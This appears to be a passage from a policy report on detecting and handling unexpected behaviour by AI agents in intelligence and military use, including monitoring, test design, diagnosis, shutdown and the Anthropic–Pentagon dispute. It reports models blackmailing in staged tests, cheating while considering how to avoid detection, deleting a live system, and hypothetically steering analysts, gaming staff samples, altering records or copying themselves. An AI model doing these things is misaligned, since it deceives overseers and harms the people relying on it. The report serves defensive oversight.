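An agent might also infer a secret from unclassified fragments, such as the date of a deployment from job advertisements and shipping notices. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) demonstrated a version of this with several agents, each holding information that became sensitive only when combined. The warning sign is a sentence that needs a higher classification than any of its sources. To find out how the agent made the inference, a reviewer can remove one source at a time and rerun the task.

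A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent inferred anything. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) asked six systems, four of them language models, 128 questions about the private affairs of 16 invented companies. For 56 of the questions, no system ever gave the correct answer. Always giving the most common answer scored 479 out of 1,842, and such guesses accounted for most of every system's score. If the agent still names the deployment date after the reviewer has removed every relevant source, it may have guessed.

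A model can also leak a secret without stating it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five leading models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a story. The word never appeared, but a second model choosing between two options was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models wrote short jokes instead, nothing leaked. An agent that has read a secret report might leave similar hints in an unclassified summary, and a search for forbidden words would not find them. An agency could test for this by giving its own agent's summaries to a second model and asking it to choose between the real secret and a decoy.

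The third ability, steering analysts towards a conclusion, is the hardest to detect because every sentence the agent writes may be accurate. The agent can steer them by choosing which reports to include, rank first or leave out. Graves compares the danger to Israel's intelligence failure in 1973. Israel had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations for war but discounted them because it assumed that Egypt would not attack before gaining air superiority.

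No public evidence shows a model steering intelligence analysts. The closest comes from Anthropic's tests. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models control of email at invented companies, and most showed some tendency to blackmail in such scenarios. That was open misconduct in a staged situation, and Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for one newer model. A second result that Graves cites is more relevant. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and a tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into words indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. Reading its answers alone might not have revealed this.

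An agency can look for steering by studying what its agent leaves out. Suppose experienced analysts pick 400 equally reliable reports, half supporting one explanation of a country's troop movements and half supporting another. If the agent cites 60 reports supporting the first explanation and 30 supporting the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The analysts must rate the reports before they see the agent's choices, or those choices may influence their ratings.

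Fourth, a cyber agent might act outside the network its operators assigned to it. The July attack is the strongest evidence that agents can do this. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, from December 2025. A coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine bug to fix and instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such agents.

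Monitors should look for any connection, account or credential outside the operation's written scope, and keep the log on a computer the AI agent cannot alter. Offensive operations are harder to monitor than defensive ones, because using stolen credentials and hiding traces may be part of the job, and much of the evidence is on the enemy's machines. Before an operation, testers can place a tempting password just outside the permitted network on a practice range and see whether the agent uses it.

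### A hazard analysis of an agent that monitors chats

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an imagined intelligence system in detail using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that treats an accident as a loss of control. An analyst names the losses to prevent, draws the loop through which people control the system, and asks how each action in it could lead to a loss. The method can therefore find dangers even when every part of the system works as intended.

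In their example, a national agency gains access to terrorism suspects' chat groups. An AI agent reads the chats and flags any bomb plot to a human intelligence officer. The loss to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified.

The control loop has four parts:

- The controlled process is the chat monitoring itself, carried out by the agent and the officers who receive its flags.
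- The sensor is a person who collects evidence of how well the agent is working.
- The controllers are the staff who judge that evidence and decide what to change.
- The actuator is a person who makes the change, for example by updating the agent, adding or excluding terms, or ordering extra screening of flagged chats.

The controllers get feedback in two ways. They check samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and they compare the agent's flags with bomb plots they learn about from other sources. The comparison works only for plots they learn about in some other way, which in the worst case happens when the bomb explodes.

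Sampling is a weak check because plots are rare. Suppose the agent leaves 100,000 chats unflagged in a month, and five of them concern a plot. If staff read 500 at random, they have about a 2.5% chance of finding any of the five. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 45,000.

Barrett and colleagues identify four ways the controllers' own actions could be unsafe. The controllers might leave an inadequate agent in service, update it when it needs no update, act too late, or return it to service too soon. The table gives some scenarios that could lead to a missed plot, each with a sign that staff might notice.

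| Part of the loop | What goes wrong | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | They don't realise that the agent's abilities or the plotters' code words have changed | Other sources reveal plots the agent did not flag |
| Actuator | Testing and approval delay an update while plotters change their language | A growing queue of approved changes |
| Controlled process | The agent puts privacy first and does not flag chats if that would identify someone | Fewer flags on chats that contain names |
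| Controlled process | The agent finds better indicators than the terms it was given and stops using the terms | Unflagged chats that contain the terms |
| Sensor | The agent predicts which chats staff will sample and follows instructions only on those | Better results on samples than on plots known from other sources |

If the agent is ignoring the staff's terms because it has found better indicators, ordering it to use those terms is a sensible response, but it makes the agent worse at finding plots and so increases the danger. Staff could avoid this by running the old and corrected versions on the same test chats before deciding which to keep.

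An agent can predict the sample only if it knows how staff choose it, so staff can draw the sample after the agent has made its decisions, using random numbers stored where the agent cannot read them. The agent might also alter the recorded chats to make its decisions look correct. Staff could expose this by comparing the recorded chats with copies taken directly from the messaging company.

Barrett and colleagues describe their list of causes as preliminary and do not estimate how likely any scenario is. Their analysis also covers only the losses they chose to list, and the explosion is the only one. It would not cover an agent that unexpectedly began naming anonymous members of unrelated political groups. An agency would have to add unlawful identification to the list of losses before it could use the method to look for ways this could happen.

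### Planted cases and other practical checks

Because random samples seldom contain a rare event, an agency can plant invented chats or documents with known answers among the real ones. Al Ameen used a similar method to find out where a system loses information. He added documents that stated an answer plainly to copies of the companies' records, then followed each fact through the system. An agency could do the same to tell whether its summariser failed to find a document, found it but omitted the fact, or reported the fact wrongly. Repeated omissions on one subject would be a reason to suspect steering. Al Ameen points out that systems perform best when facts are stated plainly, so planted chats also need euphemisms and missing context.

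Suppose an agent was right on 95% of planted cases at fielding, and the agency wants to notice if its accuracy falls to 90%. The agency accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and a 20% chance of missing a real fall. A standard approximation gives the number of cases:

n ≈ [(1.645√(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842√(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05]² ≈ 150

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the two error rates. The approximation is slightly too low because the agent makes a whole number of errors. In an exact calculation, 170 cases are enough if the agency raises an alarm at 14 or more errors.

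| In 170 planted cases | Accuracy still 95% | Accuracy down to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 8.5 | 17 |
| Chance of 14 or more errors | 4.7% | 81% |

With 50 cases and an alarm at six errors, the agency would miss the fall more than 60% of the time. If it plants five cases a day, it needs 34 days to reach 170, and a new model might arrive first under the Pentagon's 30-day goal. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and the 95% baseline is exact. If the agency has to estimate the baseline, it needs about 340 cases before the change and 340 after. A collapse in one language can also go unnoticed in the overall figure, so checking each of ten languages as reliably would take 1,700 cases.

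A planted case, such as a fake plot, could reach a real report, so a few people need a list of the planted cases and the authority to remove them before publication. The agent may also recognise a test. Graves reports that two of Anthropic's models seemed to suspect a test more often than their answers showed. Old classified cases with known outcomes may be more convincing than invented ones, as long as nothing about them has reached the model's training data.

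Parallel human analysis is better suited to detecting steering. The agency gives perhaps one question in 20 to analysts who work without the agent or its draft, then compares the two sets of sources and conclusions. A disagreement does not show who was right, but if the agent repeatedly omits reports that the analysts consider important, the agency should find out why. This check uses the staff time that the agent was meant to save, so it makes most sense for judgements that could influence a decision to use force.

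A second model from another vendor can repeat the work with little extra effort. Disagreement between the two is a good reason to look more closely, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because both may have guessed the most common answer or learned the same mistake from similar training data.

Auditors can check sources and searches without knowing the right answer. American intelligence standards require analysts to cite their sources and to separate what they know from what they infer. A Just Security article questions whether language models can meet these standards, because they generate statements from patterns across a huge body of text and can change their answers when someone repeats the question. Software that makes a model use and cite chosen documents may help, but nobody has shown publicly that it works for intelligence reports. Even a real quotation may not support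 the answer it accompanies. In Al Ameen's tests, answers that language models backed with a quotation were correct in only 49% to 73% of the cases that could be settled, so auditors have to check whether the quoted passage supports the claim.

Agencies already record searches that use an American's name or email address. However, an AI agent asked who is organising a protest can find someone without anyone typing that person's name, even if the person's messages never mention the word "protest". The log therefore has to include every search the agent wrote and every document it retrieved. The agency also needs to know which reports each agent helped write, so that it can find those reports if the agent proves unreliable.

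### The intelligence rules and their overseers

The main American rules are in *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, then the director, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. It suits unexpected capabilities better than the Pentagon's weapons directive in one respect, because it requires agencies to have a process for responding to "unexpected, inaccurate, or unintentionally biased" outputs. An unexpected output can therefore call for a response even if it is accurate.

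Agencies must also test for unexpected shifts in performance, audit their AI periodically, and enter each model in a shared registry. They must assess whether a system could "reveal or recreate" classified data it was exposed to. If it could, its output normally takes the highest classification of that data. Holtzman and West's experiment suggests this risk is hard to rule out.

The directive leaves agencies considerable freedom. Each agency chooses how often to test. It has to warn other agencies about a change only if the change could seriously disrupt their work or an assigned intelligence function, so it could keep a harmless new ability to itself. Agencies can list particularly sensitive models in separate registries, which makes it harder to compare cases across agencies. Most of the rules do not apply to free public AI that an agency uses unmodified.

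The directive requires agencies to adopt, at a minimum, the practices in the Biden administration's 2024 framework. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, the framework banned some uses of AI, listed others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum safeguards. In June 2026, NSPM-11 removed the basis for the directive's rules on risk by revoking the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It is unclear whether that phrase also covers the directive itself. If it does not, the directive's duties to test, audit and respond remain in force, because they do not depend on the framework.

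EPIC objects that NSPM-11 contains no equivalent protections, though the memorandum ordered officials to write a replacement policy by early September. The loss may matter less for the abilities described here than for AI in general because, as Just Security notes, even the 2024 framework did not address how language models weaken the rules on masking names and searching for Americans. A separate law still requires the Director of National Intelligence to maintain AI policies, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*.

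Rules can also be waived. The directive lets agencies waive minimum safeguards, but they must report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days. An October 2026 Department of Homeland Security policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use (Wilkinson 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*).

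Several bodies can check whether agencies follow the rules:

- Inspectors general audit agencies from within and receive complaints from staff. An employee can take an "urgent concern" to Congress through them, but the legal definition covers serious problems, abuses and violations of law, so a harmless surprise would not qualify.
- The intelligence committees of the House and Senate are legally entitled to know about intelligence activities, including significant failures. They depend on the agencies to recognise a failure and report it.
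- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures for one large surveillance programme. Just Security reports that any analysis it has made of AI remains classified, and that no court supervises overseas collection under Executive Order 12333.
- The NSA's AI Security Center works with companies to protect their models. The White House has told it to build partnerships that may include joint exercises in attacking AI systems. These could reveal new abilities, although the main purpose is to keep models secure from theft and sabotage.

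Staffing limits what some overseers can do. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had filled three of the ten posts in its responsible AI office by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). At that time the department reported 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In October 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). This may help agencies coordinate, but it leaves their most senior overseer with less time for each.

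### Detecting failures in other actors' AI

Intelligence agencies also have reason to watch for AI that other governments or companies have lost control of. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues proposed doing this with public information, after interviewing 14 specialists in AI, cybersecurity and open-source investigation. They consider agents that escape and acquire resources by themselves, and agents that an organisation deploys properly but that exceed their intended limits. They prioritise the second case because AI already has the abilities it requires.

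They list 12 observable traces and rate each for feasibility and value. Five of them show the range:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users publish conversations in which an AI manipulates them or ignores instructions | High | High |
| An AI does far more than its task needs, or uses great skill for a trivial aim | High | High |
| An agent sends traffic to the few cloud providers that run leading models | Medium | High |
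| An AI makes unexpected outside connections or copies itself | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Activity continues for days at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents by collecting published conversations. The specialists had the most confidence in monitoring traffic to cloud providers, because an agent that relies on a leading model has to contact the provider each time it reasons. But such monitoring is closer to signals intelligence than to open-source research, and much of the data belongs to the providers. Outsiders can observe far less of an agent that runs entirely on its owner's computers, and a rival's military would probably run its most sensitive systems this way.

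Bollinger and colleagues say that nobody had validated their framework against a real incident, because none had been confirmed when they wrote. They also accept that open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The July attack, a month later, supports that caution, because private alerts revealed it.

Nobody has measured how often the traces would cause false alarms. Ordinary agents also do more than their users ask, and people are more likely to publish a strange conversation than a dull one. For an intelligence agency, the hardest problem may be attribution, because a foreign cyber agent that has escaped its operators could connect to the same computers and steal the same files as one following orders.

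## Finding the cause and choosing a response

The cause of an alarm is hard to find even when the system is the organisation's own. Staff learn that the system has done something odd, but seldom why, and they usually have to act before they know. They need to limit the harm it could do now, but rushing to do so can destroy the evidence they will need later to explain its behaviour.

### From the alarm to the evidence

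Before anyone restarts the system, staff should copy its logs and memory, the model version, the standing instructions, the list of tools and permissions, and any pending actions. OpenAI's security staff lost evidence in July 2026 when they repaired a crashed server and unknowingly erased the agents' message board.

A vendor may have no copy of the logs a unit keeps. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security work. The software records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the requests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If a unit wipes its logs, Anthropic cannot replace them, even though it knows the model best.

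Staff also have to limit what the system can reach. Cutting the power is quick, but it can destroy the contents of the system's working memory. Withdrawing permissions is usually better, because an agent that can no longer send messages or change a target list can do little direct harm. Staff can then pause it and copy its memory intact. If it is about to send an order to a combat unit, they should block the order before copying the memory.

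Investigators next try to reproduce the behaviour on a frozen copy of the system, with the model, settings and memory it had at the time. Richard and colleagues describe software that stores every exchange between an agent and the outside world, such as search results and sensor reports, and feeds the stored responses to the copy. The copy can then repeat the episode without touching a live network. A replay can miss any cause that the software did not record. It also stalls when the copy makes a request that the original system did not make, because there is no stored response. Investigators then need a simulator or a person to supply one.

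The log records which memories and tools the agent used, but not which of them changed its behaviour. To find out, investigators change one thing at a time. They might clear the memory, remove a tool or delete a single report. They have to repeat each trial because agents vary from run to run. If the odd behaviour appears in 60% of runs, a single run without it after clearing the memory means little, since that would happen 40% of the time even if clearing the memory had no effect. Five such runs in a row would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

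Investigators who change one thing at a time can miss a cause that has a duplicate. If two false memories can each produce the behaviour alone, removing only one makes no difference, so both look harmless. They can catch this by also starting with an empty memory and adding the items back one by one.

Meanwhile, other staff should look for the same behaviour elsewhere in the fleet. If it appears in every unit that has the latest software, the update is the likely cause. If it appears only in one region, local conditions or an enemy are more likely. If it appears only in the agent that has run longest without a reset, the cause is probably something it has accumulated in memory. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because staff who check 20 other units have a 12% chance of missing a fault that affects one unit in ten.

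### When a good decision and a bad one look the same

Some alarms flag behaviour that may be correct. In one scenario by Richard and colleagues, an agent reorders priorities across several levels of command. Its output is the same whether new intelligence justified the change or the agent misread the commander's intent.

Suppose a commander orders a brigade to cross a river, and the agent moves the engineers from a northern bridge to a southern ferry. A new report says the bridge is damaged. The commander wants the tanks across, even if that takes longer, but the ferry is too small for them. The agent may have weighed the damage correctly, or it may have taken the order to mean that speed matters most. Three replays on a frozen copy of the agent can help show which explanation is right.

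| Replay | The report justified the move | The agent misread the intent | The report triggered the move, but only because the agent misread the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Ferry | Ferry | Ferry |
| Damage report removed | Bridge | Ferry | Bridge |
| Intent restated plainly | Ferry | Bridge | Bridge |

The last column is the easiest to misjudge. An investigator who only removed the report would see the engineers return to the bridge and would conclude that the agent had responded properly to intelligence. Restating the intent shows that a correctly instructed agent would have kept them there despite the damage.

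The replays show what the agent responded to, but the commander still has to judge whether the ferry was the better choice. Richard and colleagues found no accepted test for telling a sensible change of priorities from a drift in goals. They also note that a change at one level makes the levels below it reassign their units. There may be dozens of changes by the time somebody asks a question, so investigators should replay from the earliest.

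### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the commander decides that the move was wrong, and the agent keeps making similar ones. The staff consider four causes: a software fault, a changed environment, enemy interference, and behaviour the agent learned in service. They use past incidents to estimate how likely each cause is. They then clear the agent's memory, and the behaviour stops. The behaviour returns when they restore the memory.

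The staff use Bayes' rule to update the earlier estimates with this result. They multiply each cause's earlier probability by the chance of seeing the result if that cause were the true one, then divide each product by the sum of the products. All the figures are invented.

| Cause | Starting probability | Chance of this result | Product | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 60% | 0.05 | 0.0300 | 24% |
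| Changed environment | 25% | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 10% |
| Enemy interference | 12% | 0.50 | 0.0600 | 47% |
| Behaviour learned in service | 3% | 0.80 | 0.0240 | 19% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.1265 | 100% |

A program fault or a change in the surroundings would normally persist after staff cleared the agent's memory, so the behaviour would be unlikely to stop if either were the cause. If an enemy were responsible, the estimated chance of it stopping is one half, because the enemy might have planted false memories but might instead be feeding the agent false sensor data. Learned behaviour would usually stop because it is usually stored in memory, though the agent could also have written it into a shared file.

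Enemy interference is now the leading explanation, but its probability is still slightly below 50%. Learned behaviour has risen from 3% to 19%, but because it started so low, it has only moved from fourth place to third. A team that looked only at how well each cause explained the test would have ranked learned behaviour first.

The next test should distinguish between the two most likely causes. If the agent's software tags each memory with its source, the staff can delete the memories that came from outside messages and keep those the agent wrote itself. The second column below gives invented probabilities that this deletion would stop the behaviour, given the earlier result.

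| Cause | Chance that the behaviour stops | Probability if it stops | Probability if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 0.3 | 13% | 38% |
| Changed environment | 0.3 | 5% | 16% |
| Enemy interference | 0.9 | 75% | 11% |
| Behaviour learned in service | 0.2 | 7% | 35% |

If the behaviour stops, the staff have good reason to treat it as an attack. If it continues, a software fault and learned behaviour are almost equally likely, so the staff need another test to tell them apart.

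The results depend heavily on the starting estimates. In a peacetime exercise, the staff might put enemy interference at 2% and a software fault at 70%. After the same memory test, the estimates would be 43% for a software fault, 29% for learned behaviour and 12% for interference. Staff should therefore write down their starting estimates before the test, so that nobody adjusts them afterwards to fit a favourite theory. The list of causes can also be incomplete, and Bayes' rule divides 100% among the listed causes even if the true one is missing.

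### Six responses

The staff must act before they are sure of the cause, so they need responses that work for several possible causes. The times below are rough estimates. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off, but it does not specify who may order each response. The fourth column therefore follows ordinary practice for military equipment and networks.

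| Response | Speed | Can staff reverse it? | Who would normally order it | What it fails to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn operators | Minutes to hours | Yes, though distrust may linger | Any supervisor, or the programme office for all users | The behaviour itself, and errors that operators cannot see |
| Remove tools or permissions | Minutes | Easily | The unit commander or network administrator | Bad advice that the system can still give |
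| Require human approval | Minutes, if the software has the setting | Easily | The unit commander | Errors that look reasonable to a busy officer |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours to days | Usually, but recent fixes are lost meanwhile | The programme office and the official who authorizes software on the network | Enemy interference, a changed environment, and memory carried over |
| Withdraw one unit | Minutes to hours | Easily | The unit commander | The same fault in every other unit |
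| Stop the whole fleet | Minutes to order, days to confirm | Slowly, because somebody has to clear it for use | The head of the service or the regional command | The cause, and the work the fleet was doing |

The worked example shows how a test can change the value of returning to an earlier version, a natural reaction to odd software. Suppose this rollback fixes nine software faults in ten and does nothing about other causes. Its chance of ending the behaviour was 54% before the memory test and is about 21% afterwards. Clearing the memory ended the behaviour in the test, but an enemy who planted the false memories could plant them again. The staff would do better to stop outside messages from entering the agent's memory and remove its power to move units, while letting it keep reading reports and making suggestions.

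Requiring human approval is useful because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, long before any inquiry had finished. But approval slows every decision and can become routine.

### Correcting the system and returning it to service

Once investigators know the cause, they must also remove its effects. Richard and colleagues divide correction into three tasks: deciding which stored items are still valid, making sure each correction reaches everything derived from the false item, and setting a new baseline without discarding everything the agent has learned.

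Correcting everything derived from a false item is often the hardest task. Suppose the agent wrongly recorded that a bridge could carry tanks. Staff correct the entry, but the agent has already put the claim in a summary for another headquarters, and a supply agent has planned three convoys around it. Restoring an old copy of the agent's memory would remove the error there but leave it in the summary and the convoy plans. It would also delete every true report added since the copy was made. Richard and colleagues describe methods that record which items depend on which and repair the dependent ones automatically, but harm can build up before every copy is corrected.

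Testers should then rerun the original episode, variations on it, and a sample of the tests run before fielding. Even if 300 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, so restoring permissions in stages makes sense. The agent might spend a week only giving advice, then act with an officer's approval, then return to normal use.

There is no agreed threshold for how much a system's behaviour must change before its owners should retest it, return to an earlier version or withdraw it. Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue. A unit can still set its own threshold in advance, for example two unexplained changes of priority in 1,000 tasks. Otherwise it will have to choose one during an incident, when the people who need the system will argue for a high threshold.

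### Why one model makes both the fault and the stop fleet-wide

Suppose 40 drones fly together, and each has a 1% chance of misidentifying its target on any mission. If the errors are independent, two or more drones will misidentify their targets on only about 6% of missions. But if all 40 run the same model, and the error comes from a camouflage pattern they all encounter on 1% of missions, then all 40 will be wrong on those missions. Each drone's error rate is 1% in both cases, so a tester who measures one drone at a time cannot tell which case applies.

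Stopping a fleet of AI systems that run the same model differs from grounding aircraft. In December 2023 the American military grounded all its Osprey tilt-rotor aircraft, a week after one crashed off Japan and killed eight airmen. It let them fly again three months later, with new maintenance rules and limits on their distance from an airfield. Inspectors can check each aircraft for worn parts and clear those that are sound. Because copies of a model are identical, a fault in the model affects every unit. Inspectors can clear units individually only when the cause lies in their memory, tools or surroundings.

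One language model may plan supply routes, summarise intelligence and rank targets. A commander who stops it because of a targeting fault loses all three functions, which could be very harmful in a crisis. To stop the model completely, staff also need a list of everywhere it is running. OpenAI overlooked one version when it shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack.

A political dispute gives some public evidence of how long a government takes to remove a commercial model. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave its own components 180 days to comply. An agency can quickly block a chat service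 that staff open in a browser, but defence contractors had built Claude into other products, and replacing it there probably takes much longer.

Using models from several vendors reduces an agency's dependence on any one of them. Richard and colleagues recommend it because fleets built on one or two models can fail together. NSPM-11 orders agencies to bring in models from several vendors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as a way to keep any one vendor from becoming a choke point. A reserve model may share the main model's mistakes, and it helps in an emergency only if staff have already installed and tested it, which roughly doubles the testing.

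Updating the fleet in stages is a cheaper precaution. If a quarter of the drones keep the previous version for a few weeks, a fault in the new version cannot affect them, and the commander can still fly them while the rest are grounded. This slows the Pentagon's effort to install new models within 30 days of release, but only for part of the fleet.

### What a safe stopped state means

To stop a system safely, its designers have to choose in advance the condition it should enter.

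A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to circle, fly home, land somewhere else or crash in a chosen place. Circling only postpones the decision until the fuel runs low. Flying home is sensible if the fault is in target recognition, but dangerous if it is in navigation, because the drone would rely on the faulty part to get there. A simple backup controller that shares no software with the suspect part can fly the route instead. An armed drone should lock its weapons before doing anything else.

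A drone ship can cut its engines, but it will then drift. In a two-knot current it moves 48 nautical miles in a day, possibly into a shipping lane or onto rocks. Other vessels may also hit it. During a US Navy demonstration in 2025, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it. International rules require a vessel that cannot manoeuvre to show two red lights at night, so a stopped drone ship needs power for these lights, as well as for a signal that reports its position. An enemy may also seize a stopped ship. Iranian ships twice seized unmanned American vessels in 2022, then released them. In some waters it is safer for the drone ship to keep moving on a slow, simple course towards a friendly ship.

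After a planning tool is stopped, units keep carrying out the orders they have already received from it. If the tool stops partway through a set of linked changes, it may have redirected the fuel trucks but not the tanks that need the fuel. Richard and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Chang and Geng in which each agent saves its progress and records how to reverse its actions. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a headquarters. At a minimum, a safe stop should block new messages, list every order from the tool that is still in force, and give the staff the last plan that a person checked.

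### Who can stop a commercial model

A vendor can change its model or cut it off at any moment if soldiers reach it through the vendor's servers, but not if a copy runs on a secure network that the vendor cannot enter. Claude Gov ran on such a network. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

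NSPM-11 is meant to make this the rule. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary has the capability to block, disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that troops depend on. In the White House's wording, the condition about knowledge and approval may apply only to modifying a system. The White House's summary of the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the condition to disabling and degrading as well, and extends the ban to any entity, "commercial or otherwise".

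Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said the memorandum undoubtedly came from the dispute with Anthropic. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman said in the same article that the government would have to put the policy into effect contract by contract.

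The dispute began over terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After Anthropic refused to give these up, Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk in March under two laws.

The Pentagon argues that a commander cannot base plans on a tool that a private company might withhold. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable or alter its model during an operation. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. He later said the company had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for exceptions to its limits. In May, the government was still arguing that the company might cut off access at any time, while looking for ways to use its Mythos model,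 according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Anthropic answers that it has no back door or kill switch and that its two limits exist only in the contract. It says the limits reflect what it knows about how its models fail, and that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation an Anthropic executive had asked about, and offered to help move the work to another vendor.

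Courts have split over two designations of Anthropic. Judge Lin set aside one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted that the government had shifted its argument from the danger of a live shutdown to that of a poisoned update, and had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a broader law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority gave weight to the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

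The majority also held that the company's motive did not matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use models that stay "trapped in amber", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

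The public record supports Anthropic on the technical question of a live shutdown. The Pentagon's point about updates is stronger, because a military that often replaces its models has to trust whoever trains them. But this applies equally to every vendor, so it is a better reason to test each new model than to exclude one company.

### Whether the bar slows a developer who finds a dangerous fault

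Suppose a vendor discovers that its model sometimes invents coordinates when it translates target lists. NSPM-11 does not stop the vendor from warning the government, but the published text does not require a warning, name an official to receive one, set a deadline for an answer or make an exception for emergencies.

Barring the vendor from intervening changes little if the model runs on a closed network, because the vendor could not have intervened anyway. Repair is slow because Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before use.

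The bar matters more when the vendor runs the service itself and could cut it off within minutes. Suppose the military gives the model 10,000 tasks a day and one in 1,000 triggers the fault. While the vendor waits for approval, the fault would occur about once if approval takes two hours and about 20 times if it takes two days. The vendor might also need approval to block the faulty function with a filter, since that could count as degrading the system. One emergency shutdown would probably not amount to the repeated conduct for which agencies must end a contract, but after the dispute with Anthropic a cautious vendor may prefer to wait.

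There is good reason to make vendors ask before they cut off a model. A company that cannot see how soldiers are using its model might cut it off while a ship depends on it to track incoming missiles. The vendor usually knows more about the fault, and the commander knows more about what would happen if the model stopped, so neither can make a sound decision alone.

Contracts could settle much of this beforehand. The government could approve a short list of emergency measures, such as blocking one function for up to 24 hours, and name a duty officer the vendor can reach at any time. American regulators already let medical device makers get certain software changes approved in advance, and Richard and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for military agents. Read literally, though, NSPM-11 bars a company from having the capability to block a system, and any company that hosts a model on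 its own servers has that capability. Contract writers would have to rely on the looser wording in the White House's summary, or the military would itself have to run every model it depends on.

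## When stopping a system could make a crisis worse

A commander who can stop a system at once still has to decide whether stopping it is safer than letting it run. In peacetime, stopping it is usually safer because most of its work can wait. During a military standoff, losing the system may be as dangerous as its unexpected behaviour, and a rival is watching for any change.

### Two dangers in an air-defence network

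Suppose two countries have massed forces on either side of a strait. One defends its coast with a network of 12 missile batteries. The network's AI software identifies aircraft and assigns batteries to them, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. The staff notice that the network has begun pointing its fire-control radars, which guide missiles to a target, at the rival's patrol planes several minutes before they near the coast. The software has apparently learned to predict the planes' routes, an ability it was never tested for, and nobody knows whether it will go on to treat the planes as attackers.

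If the staff leave the network running, it might fire by mistake. For example, a rival's patrol plane could turn towards the coast to avoid a storm, and the software could classify the turn as the start of an attack. A battery could then launch within seconds, killing the crew, and the rival could bomb the battery in response.

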